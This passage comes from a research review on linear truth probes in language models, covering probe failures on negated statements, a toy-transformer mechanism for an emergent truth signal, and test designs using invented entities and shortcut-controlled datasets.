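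The formula also helps reconcile two explanations for why probes fail on negated statements. Bao and colleagues attribute the failure to the language model, because transfer to negations improved with more capable models. Haller and colleagues attribute it to the trained probe, because a nonlinear probe both trained and tested on negated statements lost no accuracy. Both findings can be right, because negated statements can be perfectly separable along g − q even when a probe trained along g + q fails on them. Greater capability would change the length of g compared with q.

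### How a general truth signal can arise

These shortcuts would be less worrying if we could expect models to develop a signal that does not depend on particular names. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect this, using a small transformer with a single attention layer.

They trained it on sequences of two facts, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ their attributes, as in "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are right. Otherwise, both are random. A model that can tell whether the first fact is right therefore predicts the second attribute better. With many possible attributes, the saving is

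H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction, which is greatest when ρ is one half.

They argue that false statements also cluster in real text. In a collection of news articles, pairs of events labelled "certainly false" occurred in the same article about twice as often as expected by chance. This is weak support because the labels mark events that an article presents as not having happened, and a sentence saying that an event didn't happen can be true.

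The mechanism works by cancellation. At the attribute y, the trained attention layer adds four vectors to the activation:

−α₁·(x) + α₂·(the subject that y belongs to) + β₁·(the attribute that x should have) − β₂·(y)

All four coefficients are positive. If the fact is right, y belongs to x and x should have y, so the vectors largely cancel:

(α₂ − α₁)·(x) + (β₁ − β₂)·(y)

If the fact is wrong, the four vectors are all different, so none cancel. When every coefficient is 1, the squared length of the sum is 0 for a correct fact and 4 for a wrong one.

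The model then divides each activation by its length. One part of the activation encodes the token's position and is the same in every sequence, so dividing by a smaller length leaves this part larger. If the position part starts with length 1 and we ignore the remaining parts, its length after the division is 1 after a right fact and 1/√5, or about 0.45, after a wrong one. A linear probe can separate the two cases with a threshold between these values. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, in this model, no linear classifier can separate them before the division, but one can afterwards.

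The position part does not depend on the subject, so the same probe works for every subject whose attribute the model has stored, including those absent from the probe's training data. In an experiment with 512 subjects and 99% of the facts correct, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 training batches but developed the truth signal only after about 7,500. Larger transformers trained on English sentences, one relation at a time, also memorized the facts first and developed the signal later.

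The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce a name-independent signal. It does not show that large models use this mechanism, and Ravfogel and colleagues consider that unlikely. The toy model also cannot distinguish truth from association, because the "true" attribute in its data is just the one that most often follows a subject, and with a single relation there is no false but strongly associated pair like Toronto and "the capital of Canada".

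Their experiments on LLaMA-3-8B are consistent with the theory but do not settle this. The correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable when a statement followed two false sentences than when it followed true ones, but a model could also become less confident because the preceding sentences are unusual.

### Invented entities and combined tests

A model has learned neither facts about invented places nor associations between their names. A confident score for "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" must therefore come from something other than a fact about Staakess. A probe that relies on association should call the statement false and might call its negation false too. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found confident labels on such statements even when they let the two-label probes abstain.

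Invented names may look invented, which a probe can exploit. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, a probe distinguished invented names from real but unknown ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.91, when a pure measure of familiarity should have scored about 0.5. Adding real but obscure entities helps control for this. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses well-known fictional entities, which are familiar to models but about which there are no real-world facts.

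| Test | Shortcut it detects | Result if the probe uses the shortcut | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| False countries from the same region | Similar entities | Accepts many neighbouring countries | The model may confuse them too |
| True and false statements matched for fame | Fame | AUC falls towards 0.5 | Measures of fame disagree |
| False but strongly associated pairs | Association | Calls them true | The model may have stored the same error |
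| True but weakly associated pairs | Association | Calls them false | The model may not know the fact |
| Negated statements about unseen facts | Match between subject and object | AUC falls below 0.5 | The model may handle "not" poorly |
| Invented entities | Cues that require no stored fact | Gives confident labels | The names may look invented |

Researchers can combine several of these tests in one dataset. Negating each of the four kinds of statement about Toronto gives eight, half of them true. If all eight are equally common, a probe that uses only association is 50% accurate, and so is one that uses only the presence of "not" or only whether the relation holds between the two names. Each relation also has to occur equally often in true and false statements, or its wording will predict the label. If the probe is also trained on such a dataset, none of these shortcuts alone will help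 it predict the labels. The dataset would meet von Klinski and colleagues' call for training data in which truth does not correlate with the concepts that usually accompany it.
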